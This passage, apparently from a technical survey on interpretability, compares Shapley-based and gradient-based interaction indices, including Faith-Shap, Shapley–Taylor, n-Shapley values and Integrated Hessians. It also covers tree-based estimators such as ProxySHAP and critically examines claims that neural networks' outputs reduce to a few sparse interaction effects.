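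| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The better fit comes with a score that is easy to misread. Variable 1 scores −1, even though adding it never lowers the model's output. The negative score only offsets the pair scores, which would otherwise overstate the output when two variables are present. The score also depends heavily on the size limit. Variable 1 scores 2 if the index reports only single variables, −1 if it also reports pairs, and 0 if it reports all three sizes. Under Shapley–Taylor, the corresponding scores are 2, 0 and 0.

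### n-Shapley values

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) keep the Shapley interaction index I(S) for the largest reported sets and correct the scores of smaller sets so that the total is right. Their n-Shapley values are ordinary Shapley values at n = 1. Each time n rises by one, the method adds the scores I(S) for sets of size n. It then corrects each smaller set's score by adding a constant times the sum of the new scores for the sets that contain it. The constants are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6.

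For n = 2, a variable's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. In the three-way example, this gives 2 − (3 + 3)/2 = −1. For n = 3, the correction also adds 1/6 of the three-way score of 6, which raises the variable's score to 0, its dividend.

Dhamdhere and colleagues had considered the same repair for pairs and rejected it because it can give helpful variables negative scores. In their example, x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), they report a score of 1 − c/3 for each variable. Their formula gives 1 − c/6, so the score is negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. Their objection still holds, but it applies equally to Faith-Shap, which gives the same scores in this example.

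Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values differ once an effect involves four variables. For a four-variable effect of 60, n-Shapley values with n = 2 give each pair 20 and each variable −15, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 18 and each variable −12.

Bordt and von Luxburg also show that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the dividends if no effect in the model involves more variables than the index reports. In the running example, all three assign 2, 0 and 3 to the single variables and 6 to the pair {1,2}. The result holds if the user fills in absent variables by marginal sampling. With conditional sampling, it also requires the variables to be independent, because dependence in the data can create higher-order effects that the model does not contain.

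### Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers

The four indices above use only the game, so they cannot tell x1·x2·x3 from x1²·x2·x3. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend Integrated Gradients (IG) to pairs. Their reason is that knowing which features mattered may not explain why they mattered. Integrated Hessians applies IG to its own output. It treats variable j's IG score as a function of the input and asks how much variable i contributes to it:

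IH_ij = IG_i(IG_j(f)) + IG_j(IG_i(f)), and IH_i = IG_i(IG_i(f)).

IG gives each variable a degree-based share, κ_i/d, of each Taylor term. Applying this rule twice gives each single variable a share of κ_i²/d² and each pair a share of 2·κ_i·κ_j/d². In the three-way example, each variable gets 1/9 of the 6 units, or 2/3, and each pair gets 2/9, or 4/3. Adding half of a variable's pair scores to its own score recovers its IG score, which here is 2/3 + ½(4/3 + 4/3) = 2.

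Lundstrom and Razaviyayn criticize Integrated Hessians for also splitting effects that would fit within the size limit. In the running example, variables 1 and 2 produce 6 units together, and a pairwise index could report all 6 under {1,2}. Integrated Hessians reports only 8/3 there. It adds 8/3 to variable 1's own score and gives 2/3 to variable 2, which has no effect alone. Their augmented version of Integrated Hessians reports every effect within the limit in full and applies the double rule only to larger effects.

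Integrated Hessians also has a problem with ReLU networks. Its pair scores depend on second derivatives, which are zero wherever they exist in these networks because the networks are piecewise linear. For min(x1, x2) at (1,3), with a zero baseline, the method assigns the full output of 1 to variable 1 and 0 to the pair, although the function's only dividend belongs to the pair. To apply the method to a ReLU network, a user would first have to substitute a smooth activation such as softplus, and would then be explaining a slightly different model, although Janizek and colleagues present the method as suitable for any architecture.

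Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose Sum of Powers, which combines degrees with the Shapley–Taylor policy of sending large effects only to the largest reported sets. At a limit of two, each variable's share κ_i/d of a larger term goes in equal parts to the pairs that contain it. A pair in a term with t variables therefore receives

(κ_i + κ_j) / ((t − 1)·d).

For 6·x1·x2·x3, all degrees are equal and the pairs get 2 each, as under Shapley–Taylor. For 6·x1²·x2·x3, the two methods differ:

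| Index | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Sum of Powers and IG each have their own rule for products of powers, and each is the only method that follows its rule and satisfies linearity and the continuity condition, at least for models whose Taylor series converges.

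### The allocation choice returns

Indices that stop at pairs cannot report effects of three or more variables. Like single-score methods, they differ in how they divide the effects they cannot report. The next table gives each index's shares of an effect among t ≥ 3 variables, assuming equal degrees for Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers.

| Index | Share of each single variable | Share of each pair |
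|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) |
| Shapley–Taylor, Sum of Powers | 0 | 2/(t(t − 1)) |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 6/(t(t + 1)) |
| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −(t − 2)/(2t) | 1/(t − 1) |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/t² | 2/t² |

For single-variable scores, only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms. For an index that also scores pairs, the axioms leave one free number for each possible number of interacting variables from two upwards, or nine for a model with ten variables. Requiring the index to report pair effects in full fixes one of the nine, and an extra axiom has to fix the rest. Tsai and colleagues consider two such axioms, the recursive and interaction distribution axioms, less natural than the original four. Their own extra condition, a best fit under KernelSHAP's weights, is easier to justify to a user who wants to predict masked outputs,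 but it has less appeal for one who wants each score to describe an effect of the set of variables it is assigned to.

The choice of index matters most for effects among many variables. If 100 variables jointly produce an effect of 1, the n-Shapley pair scores add up to 50 and the single scores to −49. These scores are complete only because the two large totals nearly cancel. The corresponding totals are about 2.9 and −1.9 with Faith-Shap, and 1 and 0 with Shapley–Taylor.

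For pairs, game-based indices differ mainly in how many other variables they assume to be present. If each of the others is present with probability p, the interaction of variables 1 and 2 in the three-way example is 6p on average. The Shapley interaction index weights every p between 0 and 1 equally. Shapley–Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − p), which favours contexts where most variables are absent. Faith-Shap uses 6p(1 − p), which favours contexts where about half are present. Averaging 6p with these weights gives 3, 2 and 3 respectively. The choice matters to users interested in interactions at the real input, where every variable is present, because Shapley–Taylor gives that context the least weight of the three.

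Despite these differences, the complete game-based indices (Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values) can all be reduced to the Shapley value. To do this, a user splits each pair's score equally between its two variables and adds the shares to the variables' own scores. In the three-way example, 0 + 1 + 1 and −1 + 1.5 + 1.5 both equal 2. The totals always match because they satisfy the four axioms that single out the Shapley value. Bordt and von Luxburg use this property to draw n-Shapley values as stacked bars, in which each variable's bar contains its share of every interaction.

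Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one best index exists, because different sets of reasonable axioms each lead to a different method. They suggest that an index that assigns large effects to the largest sets may suit finding strong interactions of one particular size, while a repeated rule such as Integrated Hessians may suit emphasising interactions of every size up to the limit. This advice is sensible, but the worked example gives a more specific basis for choosing. Faith-Shap predicts masked outputs best, Shapley–Taylor keeps small sets free of larger effects, and the Shapley interaction index measures how the presence of one variable changes another's Shapley value.

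### Reporting every dividend

When Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values report sets of every size, no dividends from larger sets are left to divide, so all three indices return the same list of dividends. But each extra variable doubles the length of that list.

The full list still depends on how the user removes variables. In the earlier example, x1·x2 has different dividends under the baselines (0,0) and (1,1). Bordt and von Luxburg prove that whenever a function is written as a sum of parts, one for each set of variables, those parts are the dividends of some game.

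Dividends of many variables are also hard to estimate if the outputs come from sampling. The dividend of s variables combines 2^s outputs. If each output has an independent random error of the same size, the dividend's typical error is 2^(s/2) times that of a single output, or about 3 times for three variables and 11 times for seven.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose only effect involves a chosen number of variables. They used between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to estimate each masked output. They could measure a three-way effect precisely, but could reliably detect only the existence of a seven-way effect. With too few samples, the estimates also contained smaller interactions that the function does not have. A fixed baseline avoids this sampling error because one run of the model then gives each masked output exactly.

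### Interactions in language models

Pair scores are easiest to read in examples from sentences. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley–Taylor index to a network that classifies film reviews. In one review, the word "both" strengthened "inspiring", an interaction equal to 0.1 of the total change in output. In another, "crisp" counted for more because it followed an opening "A", with an interaction of 0.48. In a model that answers questions about a paragraph, the index linked "percentage" in the question to "percent" in the text, a match that a list of important single words would not reveal.

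Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to the language model BERT, which they had trained to judge the first two sentences of film reviews. In "I have never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818. The phrase "only good" scored −0.375 in a review that called a film's one good element an exception.

These examples show that the scores can match a reader's understanding of a sentence. The researchers selected them as interesting cases, so the examples do not show how often pair scores are this clear. They also do not show that people predict a model's behaviour better when they see pair scores than when they see only word scores. A test of that would need to give each kind of explanation to a separate group and ask both groups to predict the model's output on altered sentences.

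Dhamdhere and colleagues could not compute the index exactly for long texts, so they first used a method such as IG to select a few influential words and then searched for interactions among them. This saves time, but it can miss interactions between variables whose individual scores are low. In exclusive-or, for example, IG gives both variables zero, so the filter would discard them even though they interact.

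### Estimating interactions with fewer model calls

Computing any of the game-based indices exactly generally takes 2ⁿ runs of a model with n variables. Tsai and colleagues compared how many runs three of the indices need for an accurate estimate, defined as an average squared error below 0.001 for pairs of variables. They used 15-word reviews and a bank's marketing data with 17 variables.

| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
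|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| All masked inputs | 32,768 | 131,072 |

Part of the gap comes from how the indices were estimated. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a regression that favours small coefficients, and the other two indices by sampling random orders. A better estimator for the Shapley interaction index could therefore narrow the gap.

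Later work has produced such estimators. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs among earlier ones. SHAP-IQ is fast because it reuses every model run for every score, but its estimates are noisy. KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression and is accurate, but it needs many runs to fit all the interaction terms. ProxySPEX trains decision trees to approximate the game and calculates interactions from the trees, which works well with few runs.

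A tree-based stand-in for the model can also improve estimates of single-variable scores. Fumagalli and colleagues report in their PolySHAP paper that ProxySPEX, which uses such a stand-in, estimates these scores more accurately than KernelSHAP when there are fewer than five model runs per variable (for example, fewer than 500 runs for 100 variables). With more runs, the two methods are about equally accurate.

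ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues introduce, also uses trees. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of masked inputs.
2. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the output from the list of variables kept.
3. Calculate the interaction scores of the trees exactly.
4. If there are enough samples, estimate the interactions in the trees' remaining errors and add them to the scores.

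The exact calculation in step 3 is possible because each leaf of a tree is a simple game. Suppose that a leaf adds 1 to the output if variable 1 is present and variable 2 is absent. With z_i equal to 1 for a present variable and 0 for an absent one, the leaf computes

z_1·(1 − z_2) = z_1 − z_1·z_2.

Its dividends are therefore 1 for variable 1 and −1 for the pair. Adding up the contributions of all the leaves gives the ensemble's scores. Computing each interaction takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. ProxySPEX instead converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and derives the scores from them. In the worst case, that conversion takes time proportional to 4 to the power of the tree's depth, so ProxySPEX has to cut the calculation short for deep trees.

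Without the correction in step 4, the result describes the trees and not the model. The correction removes this bias but adds sampling noise. For the Shapley interaction index, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of such a correction is at most on the order of n^(k−1)/m, where k ≥ 2 is the size of the largest sets and m is the number of model runs. With n = 100 variables, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples, so triples need far more runs. The theorem assumes fresh samples for the correction, but ProxySHAP reuses the samples that trained the trees.

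In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction again improved estimates for single variables, and for pairs in small and medium-sized games, but it often made estimates of larger interactions worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 variables.

In reported tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. This held both with few model runs, where ProxySPEX had been the best method, and with many, where KernelSHAP-IQ had been. ProxySHAP was also applied to inputs with thousands of variables, and needed only 2,048 runs to explain how SigLIP-2, a model that compares images with captions, matched parts of a picture to words.

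These errors measure how closely an estimate matches the chosen index, so they cannot show which index to choose. ProxySHAP can calculate up to ten indices from one set of trees, so checking whether a conclusion depends on the choice of index takes little computation.

A pair that scores zero may still interact, especially in large inputs. The trees give a pair a nonzero score only if some path from the root to a leaf tests both variables. With thousands of variables, most pairs therefore score exactly zero, and the correction that might recover a missed interaction is too noisy. A user who suspects a particular pair can check it by computing Δ_ij(T) for a chosen context T, which takes four model runs.

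## Whether a network's output reduces to a few interactions

A full list of dividends is readable only if nearly all of them are close to zero. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also made the fourteen-method argument, claims that this is usually true of trained networks. They describe the output for one input as the sum of a few dozen interaction effects, each of which behaves like a symbolic concept. For example, the words "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner".

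The claim also matters for the fourteen-method argument, because if a network really works through a small number of interactions, a method that divides them among the variables is dividing real parts of the network's computation. Writing a method in terms of dividends proves little by itself.

The claim has three parts, which need different evidence. The first is that the dividends add up to the network's output on every masked input. As shown earlier, this is true of every function, so it needs no experiment. The second is that only a few dividends are large, which is false for some functions and has to be measured. The third is that the large dividends are the network's own concepts, which could be false even if the first two parts are true.

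### The networks and their variables

Exact dividends for n variables require 2ⁿ runs of the network, so the experiments used few variables. The table gives some typical cases.

| Data | Variables | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 12 columns | 4,096 |
| Television news clips | 10 columns | 1,024 |
| Tic-tac-toe boards | 9 squares | 512 |
| Point clouds of motorbikes | 9 parts, such as the seat and front wheel | 512 |
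| Photographs of faces | 9 parts, such as the nose and left eye | 512 |
| Photographs of birds | 8 parts, such as the head and wing | 256 |

Ren and colleagues explained small networks and tree ensembles trained on tabular data, language networks trained to judge film reviews and grammar, and image networks trained on digits and faces. Most of these models performed well, but the grammar networks classified only about 65% of sentences correctly. Li and Zhang added networks trained on the boards, birds and point clouds, all of which were at least 95% accurate.

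People marked the parts of the images and point clouds by hand. A motorbike's point cloud has 2,500 points, and when the points of a wheel are grouped into one variable, all interactions among them become part of the wheel's independent effect. A short list of effects for nine parts therefore does not imply a short list for 2,500 points. Li and Zhang also tried regions that an algorithm drew on photographs of faces, and most effects were again close to zero. This suggests that the result does not depend on marking the parts by hand, but it may still depend on grouping points or pixels into larger variables.

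### How many effects are large

Li and Zhang call an effect salient if it exceeds 5% of the largest effect for the same input. They found about 20 to 80 salient effects per input. For nine variables, that is between 4% and 16% of the possible sets.

A rough calculation suggests that if a ten-variable model's outputs on its 1,024 masked inputs were independent random numbers, more than half of the dividends would pass the 5% threshold. Sparsity in this sense is therefore a property of the trained networks, although 80 combinations are still a lot to read.

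The count also depends on the researchers' choices. The baseline adjustment mentioned earlier lowers it, though Ren and colleagues let each baseline value move by at most a tenth of the variable's standard deviation. The count can also change with the scale used for the classifier's output. Both papers use the log-odds of the correct class. If those log-odds are x1 + x2, the model has no interaction effect on that scale, but the corresponding probability, the sigmoid of x1 + x2, has an interaction effect of −0.28 at (2,2), as in the earlier example.

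### How well a few effects rebuild the output

Many small effects can add up to a large one. With 12 variables, 4,000 effects that are each 1% of the size of the largest could add up to 40 times its size. A count of salient effects therefore needs an accompanying test of how well those effects reproduce the network's outputs.

Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 effects are enough to approximate the output of most of their networks. They remove the others one at a time, at each step choosing the removal that leaves the smallest error over all masked inputs. To measure how much the kept effects explain, they use the ratio

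R = Σ|H(S)| / (Σ|H(S)| + |Δ|),

where the sums run over the kept sets and Δ is the part of the full output that the kept effects miss. This ratio has two weaknesses. It checks only the unmasked input, and large effects that cancel each other raise it. If the kept effects are 50 and −50 and the output is 1, they predict 0 and miss the whole output, yet R is 100/101, or 99%.

A second measure, the average squared error over all masked inputs, avoids both problems. For a five-layer network on the census data, Ren and colleagues report an error of 55.6 for the Shapley values and less than 10⁻¹¹ for their own method. An error that small is rounding error, which suggests that they included all 4,096 dividends. If so, algebra already guarantees the exact fit. Computing the error with only the 10 to 100 kept effects would test sparsity directly.

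### Transfer between inputs

If the salient effects are patterns a network has learned, the same ones should recur across inputs. Li and Zhang tested this by collecting the sets most often salient within a class, this time using a threshold of 10%. A collection of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of an input's salient sets. With nine variables, 100 sets chosen at random would cover about 20%.

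Part of this agreement follows from the definition. The dividend of S depends only on the baseline and the values of the variables in S, because the formula masks everything else. Li and Zhang compared tic-tac-toe boards on which player X had filled the middle row. The dividend of that row must be identical on all of these boards, whatever the network has learned. For the same reason, all seven dividends for the words "not", "very" and "smart" match to three decimal places in two sentences that Ren and colleagues compared. Transfer between photographs is stronger evidence, because the same part of a face looks different in each one.

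Li and Zhang also checked whether a set's effect had the same sign whenever it was salient. On average, more than 80% of a set's salient effects shared the more common sign. The lowest possible value is 50%, and a set that is salient only once automatically gets 100%, but the average gives less weight to rare sets.

The most useful control was training on corrupted data. When Li and Zhang gave random labels to some training examples, the salient sets recurred less often and their signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. The dividends fit the outputs exactly in every case, so this difference must come from what the networks learned.

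### Transfer between networks

Separately trained networks agree on the largest effects, but much less on the full list of salient sets. For two VGG-16 image networks trained on digits, Li and Zhang found that 56% of the first network's salient sets were also salient in the second. When they counted only sets whose effects exceeded 30% of the first network's largest, the figure rose to 96%. Some of this rise is expected, because they kept the second network's threshold at 5%. Random selections of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5%.

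Ren and colleagues used a stricter measure that compares the sizes of all effects:

J = Σ min(|H(S)|, |H′(S)|) / Σ max(|H(S)|, |H′(S)|),

where H and H′ are the dividends in the two networks. It equals 1 if all the sizes match. Pairs of ordinary five-layer networks on the three tabular datasets scored only 0.25 to 0.38. Training on deliberately disturbed inputs raised the scores to between 0.47 and 0.63.

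Neither measure accounts for the sign of an effect. If a set has an effect of 2 in one network and −2 in the other, both measures count this as agreement, even though the set pushes the two outputs in opposite directions.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, try to explain why the dividends are sparse. Let ū(m) be the average rise in output above the baseline when m of the n variables are kept. The theorem has three conditions:

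1. No set of more than M variables has an effect, where M is less than n.
2. The average ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. For some positive number p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is at most m.

The third condition limits how quickly the average output may fall as the user masks more variables. Keeping half of the variables preserves at least half of that output if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2.

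The proof first limits the total effect of all sets of one size. Write A_k for the sum of all k-variable dividends. A given set of k variables survives in a fraction C(m,k)/C(n,k) of the masked inputs that keep m variables, so

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A_k.

The third condition limits the full output to n^p times ū(1), the average effect of a single variable. The second condition prevents the averages between these two from exceeding the full output. From these limits on ū, the paper shows that the totals A_k are of order n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term.

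The second part of the proof turns this total into a count. Let η_k be A_k divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same dividends, so that η_k is 1 if they are all positive and close to 0 if they nearly cancel. The absolute values then add up to |A_k|/|η_k|. If every large effect is at least τ, the number of large effects cannot exceed

|A_k| / (τ · |η_k|).

For example, if the total is 12, the threshold is 0.5 and η_k is 0.5, there are at most 48 large effects.

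The bound's weak point is η_k, which the three conditions do not control. Ten variables have 252 sets of five. If the effects of these sets were equal in size and random in sign, |η_k| would typically be about 0.05, making the bound 20 times looser than without cancellation. Ren, Gao and colleagues treat near-cancellation as a separate case with a much higher bound. But finding η_k requires computing the dividends, and one can then count the large ones directly.

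### Testing the theorem on language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models and 1,000 sentences, with ten words of each sentence as the variables.

| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Average number of large effects | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The actual counts are low compared with the 1,023 nonempty sets that ten words can form. They were still fairly low in sentences that broke the second condition, where the three models averaged between 43 and 80 large effects, so that condition is not necessary for sparsity. The estimated values of p were about 0.9 to 1.5, so the output did not collapse when the researchers masked some of the words.

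The first condition hardly restricted anything in this test because, with ten variables and M set to 9, it ruled out only the effect of the full set. A smaller M would make the condition stricter, and the paper reports that the effects of large sets were usually close to zero in these models.

The theorem would be most useful for long inputs, where a bound that grows like a power of n is far below 2ⁿ. But exact counts are impossible for long inputs, so nobody can check the result that way. The three models date from 2022 and 2023 and have at most seven billion parameters, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems.

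Estimators that need fewer runs, such as the tree-based ones in the previous section, can handle larger inputs. Their accuracy is some evidence that real games have a simple structure, but a game with a simple structure can still have many nonzero dividends. For example, a decision tree with 11 leaves can compute the "or" of ten variables, which has 1,023 of them.

### When the conditions fail

Ren, Gao and colleagues list several cases in which the dividends are not sparse. One is parity, where the output is 1 if the number of kept variables is odd and −1 if it is even. A set of s variables has a dividend of size 2^s, so with ten variables the largest dividend has size 1,024, although the output is always 1 or −1. The average output goes up and down as m increases, which breaks the second condition. Periodic functions and random noise in the output cause similar problems.

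Parity is an unusual task, but an earlier paper from the same group studied ordinary image and tabular networks. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly two variables interact when m others are present, averaged over pairs and contexts. The image inputs were divided into 256 patches, and the tabular inputs had 10 or 12 variables. Interactions were strong when very few or nearly all of the other variables were present, and weak when about half were.

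This finding can be consistent with the assumption that large sets have no effects, because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a pair's own dividend is 1 and its dividends with each possible third variable add up to −2. Its average interaction is then 1 when no other variable is present, 0 when half are and −1 when all are. The strength is lowest in the middle, even though no effect involves more than three variables. However, a strength that rises steeply only when more than 90% of the variables are present would require effects among larger sets.

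### Adding "or" effects

An "or" relation among many variables is the most realistic exception to sparsity. For example, an image network may recognise the sky from any one of several blue patches. With ten patches, this single relation produces 1,023 dividends, each equal to 1 or −1.

This is why the group's later work splits the output into AND and OR effects. Suppose a model's output is the sum of "x1 or x2 or x3" and x4·x5. When all five variables are 1 and the baseline is zero, the model has eight nonzero dividends. With the right split, it has one OR effect and one AND effect.

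The penalty that selects the split is designed to favour sparsity, and Li and Zhang state that they use OR effects to obtain sparser results. For ten variables, there are 2,037 different AND and OR terms available to describe 1,024 outputs. The extra terms can push many effects below the threshold, but they cannot make an arbitrary list of outputs exactly sparse, because describing 1,024 unrelated numbers still takes about that many terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues also mention removing small amounts of presumed noise from the outputs, which shortens the list of effects but makes the fit less exact.

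The penalty can also leave the description undecided. For the additive model x1 + x2 at (1,1), with a zero baseline, the obvious description has two independent effects of 1. But the outputs also equal the sum of "x1 and x2" and "x1 or x2":

| Variables kept | x1 and x2 | x1 or x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each description has two effects with a total size of 2, so a penalty on the number or total size of the effects does not favor either one. The second description contains two interactions, although the model has none. A short AND–OR list therefore shows that the outputs have a short description, but other descriptions may be equally short. Fitting the same kind of list to the outputs in shuffled order would show how much of the sparsity comes from the fitting.

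### Whether the effects are the network's concepts

The best evidence that the effects can be called concepts comes from networks trained on known rules. Ren and colleagues wrote ten functions of eight variables from AND and OR operations, such as "x1 and x2 are both positive, or x3 and x5 are", and trained networks to reproduce them. For each input, they listed the m combinations of variables that the rules should detect and compared them with the m combinations with the largest dividends. The overlap, measured as the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.97 and 0.98 for the two types of network. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.87 and 0.90. So when a network has learned a rule about certain variables, the dividends can identify them. But the method was given the correct number of combinations, and the functions were built from only a few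 rules.

Examples from ordinary text are harder to interpret. Li and Zhang asked why OPT-1.3B would continue "Diabetes is a chronic condition that affects how the body uses and stores" with the word "glucoses". "Diabetes" alone had an effect of 3.10 and the pair "body" and "stores" had 3.08, which makes sense. But the three words together had an effect of −2.01. This negative effect probably corrects for double-counting two overlapping clues, as in the "or" example, rather than representing a concept that makes "glucoses" less likely. The set of "affects", "and" and "stores" had an effect of 2.62, but it is unclear what concept it would represent.

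Even better examples would not let the dividends show how the network computes its outputs, because the dividends depend only on those outputs. For example, the two ways of wiring x1·x2·x3 have the same dividends, although only one of them computes x1·x2 along the way. The number of effects also depends on the baseline. At (3,2), x1·x2 has one effect with the baseline (0,0) and three with (1,1). If each effect were a concept in the network, the number of concepts would depend on which baseline the user chose after training.

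The group's statements have become more cautious. Li and Zhang write that no theory guarantees that a large effect represents a meaningful concept, and that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network. They cite the sparsity theorem under an earlier title that referred to "symbolic concepts", which a later version replaced with "interaction primitives". The later version sets aside questions about cognition and addresses only whether a small set of patterns can account for the outputs on masked inputs.

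The experiments support this narrower claim reasonably well for inputs of about ten variables. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to look inside the network, for example by disabling the components that respond to "green hand" and checking whether that dividend disappears while the others stay the same. Without such evidence, a short list of dividends summarises how the network responds to masking, and attribution methods that divide those dividends may not be dividing units that the network uses.
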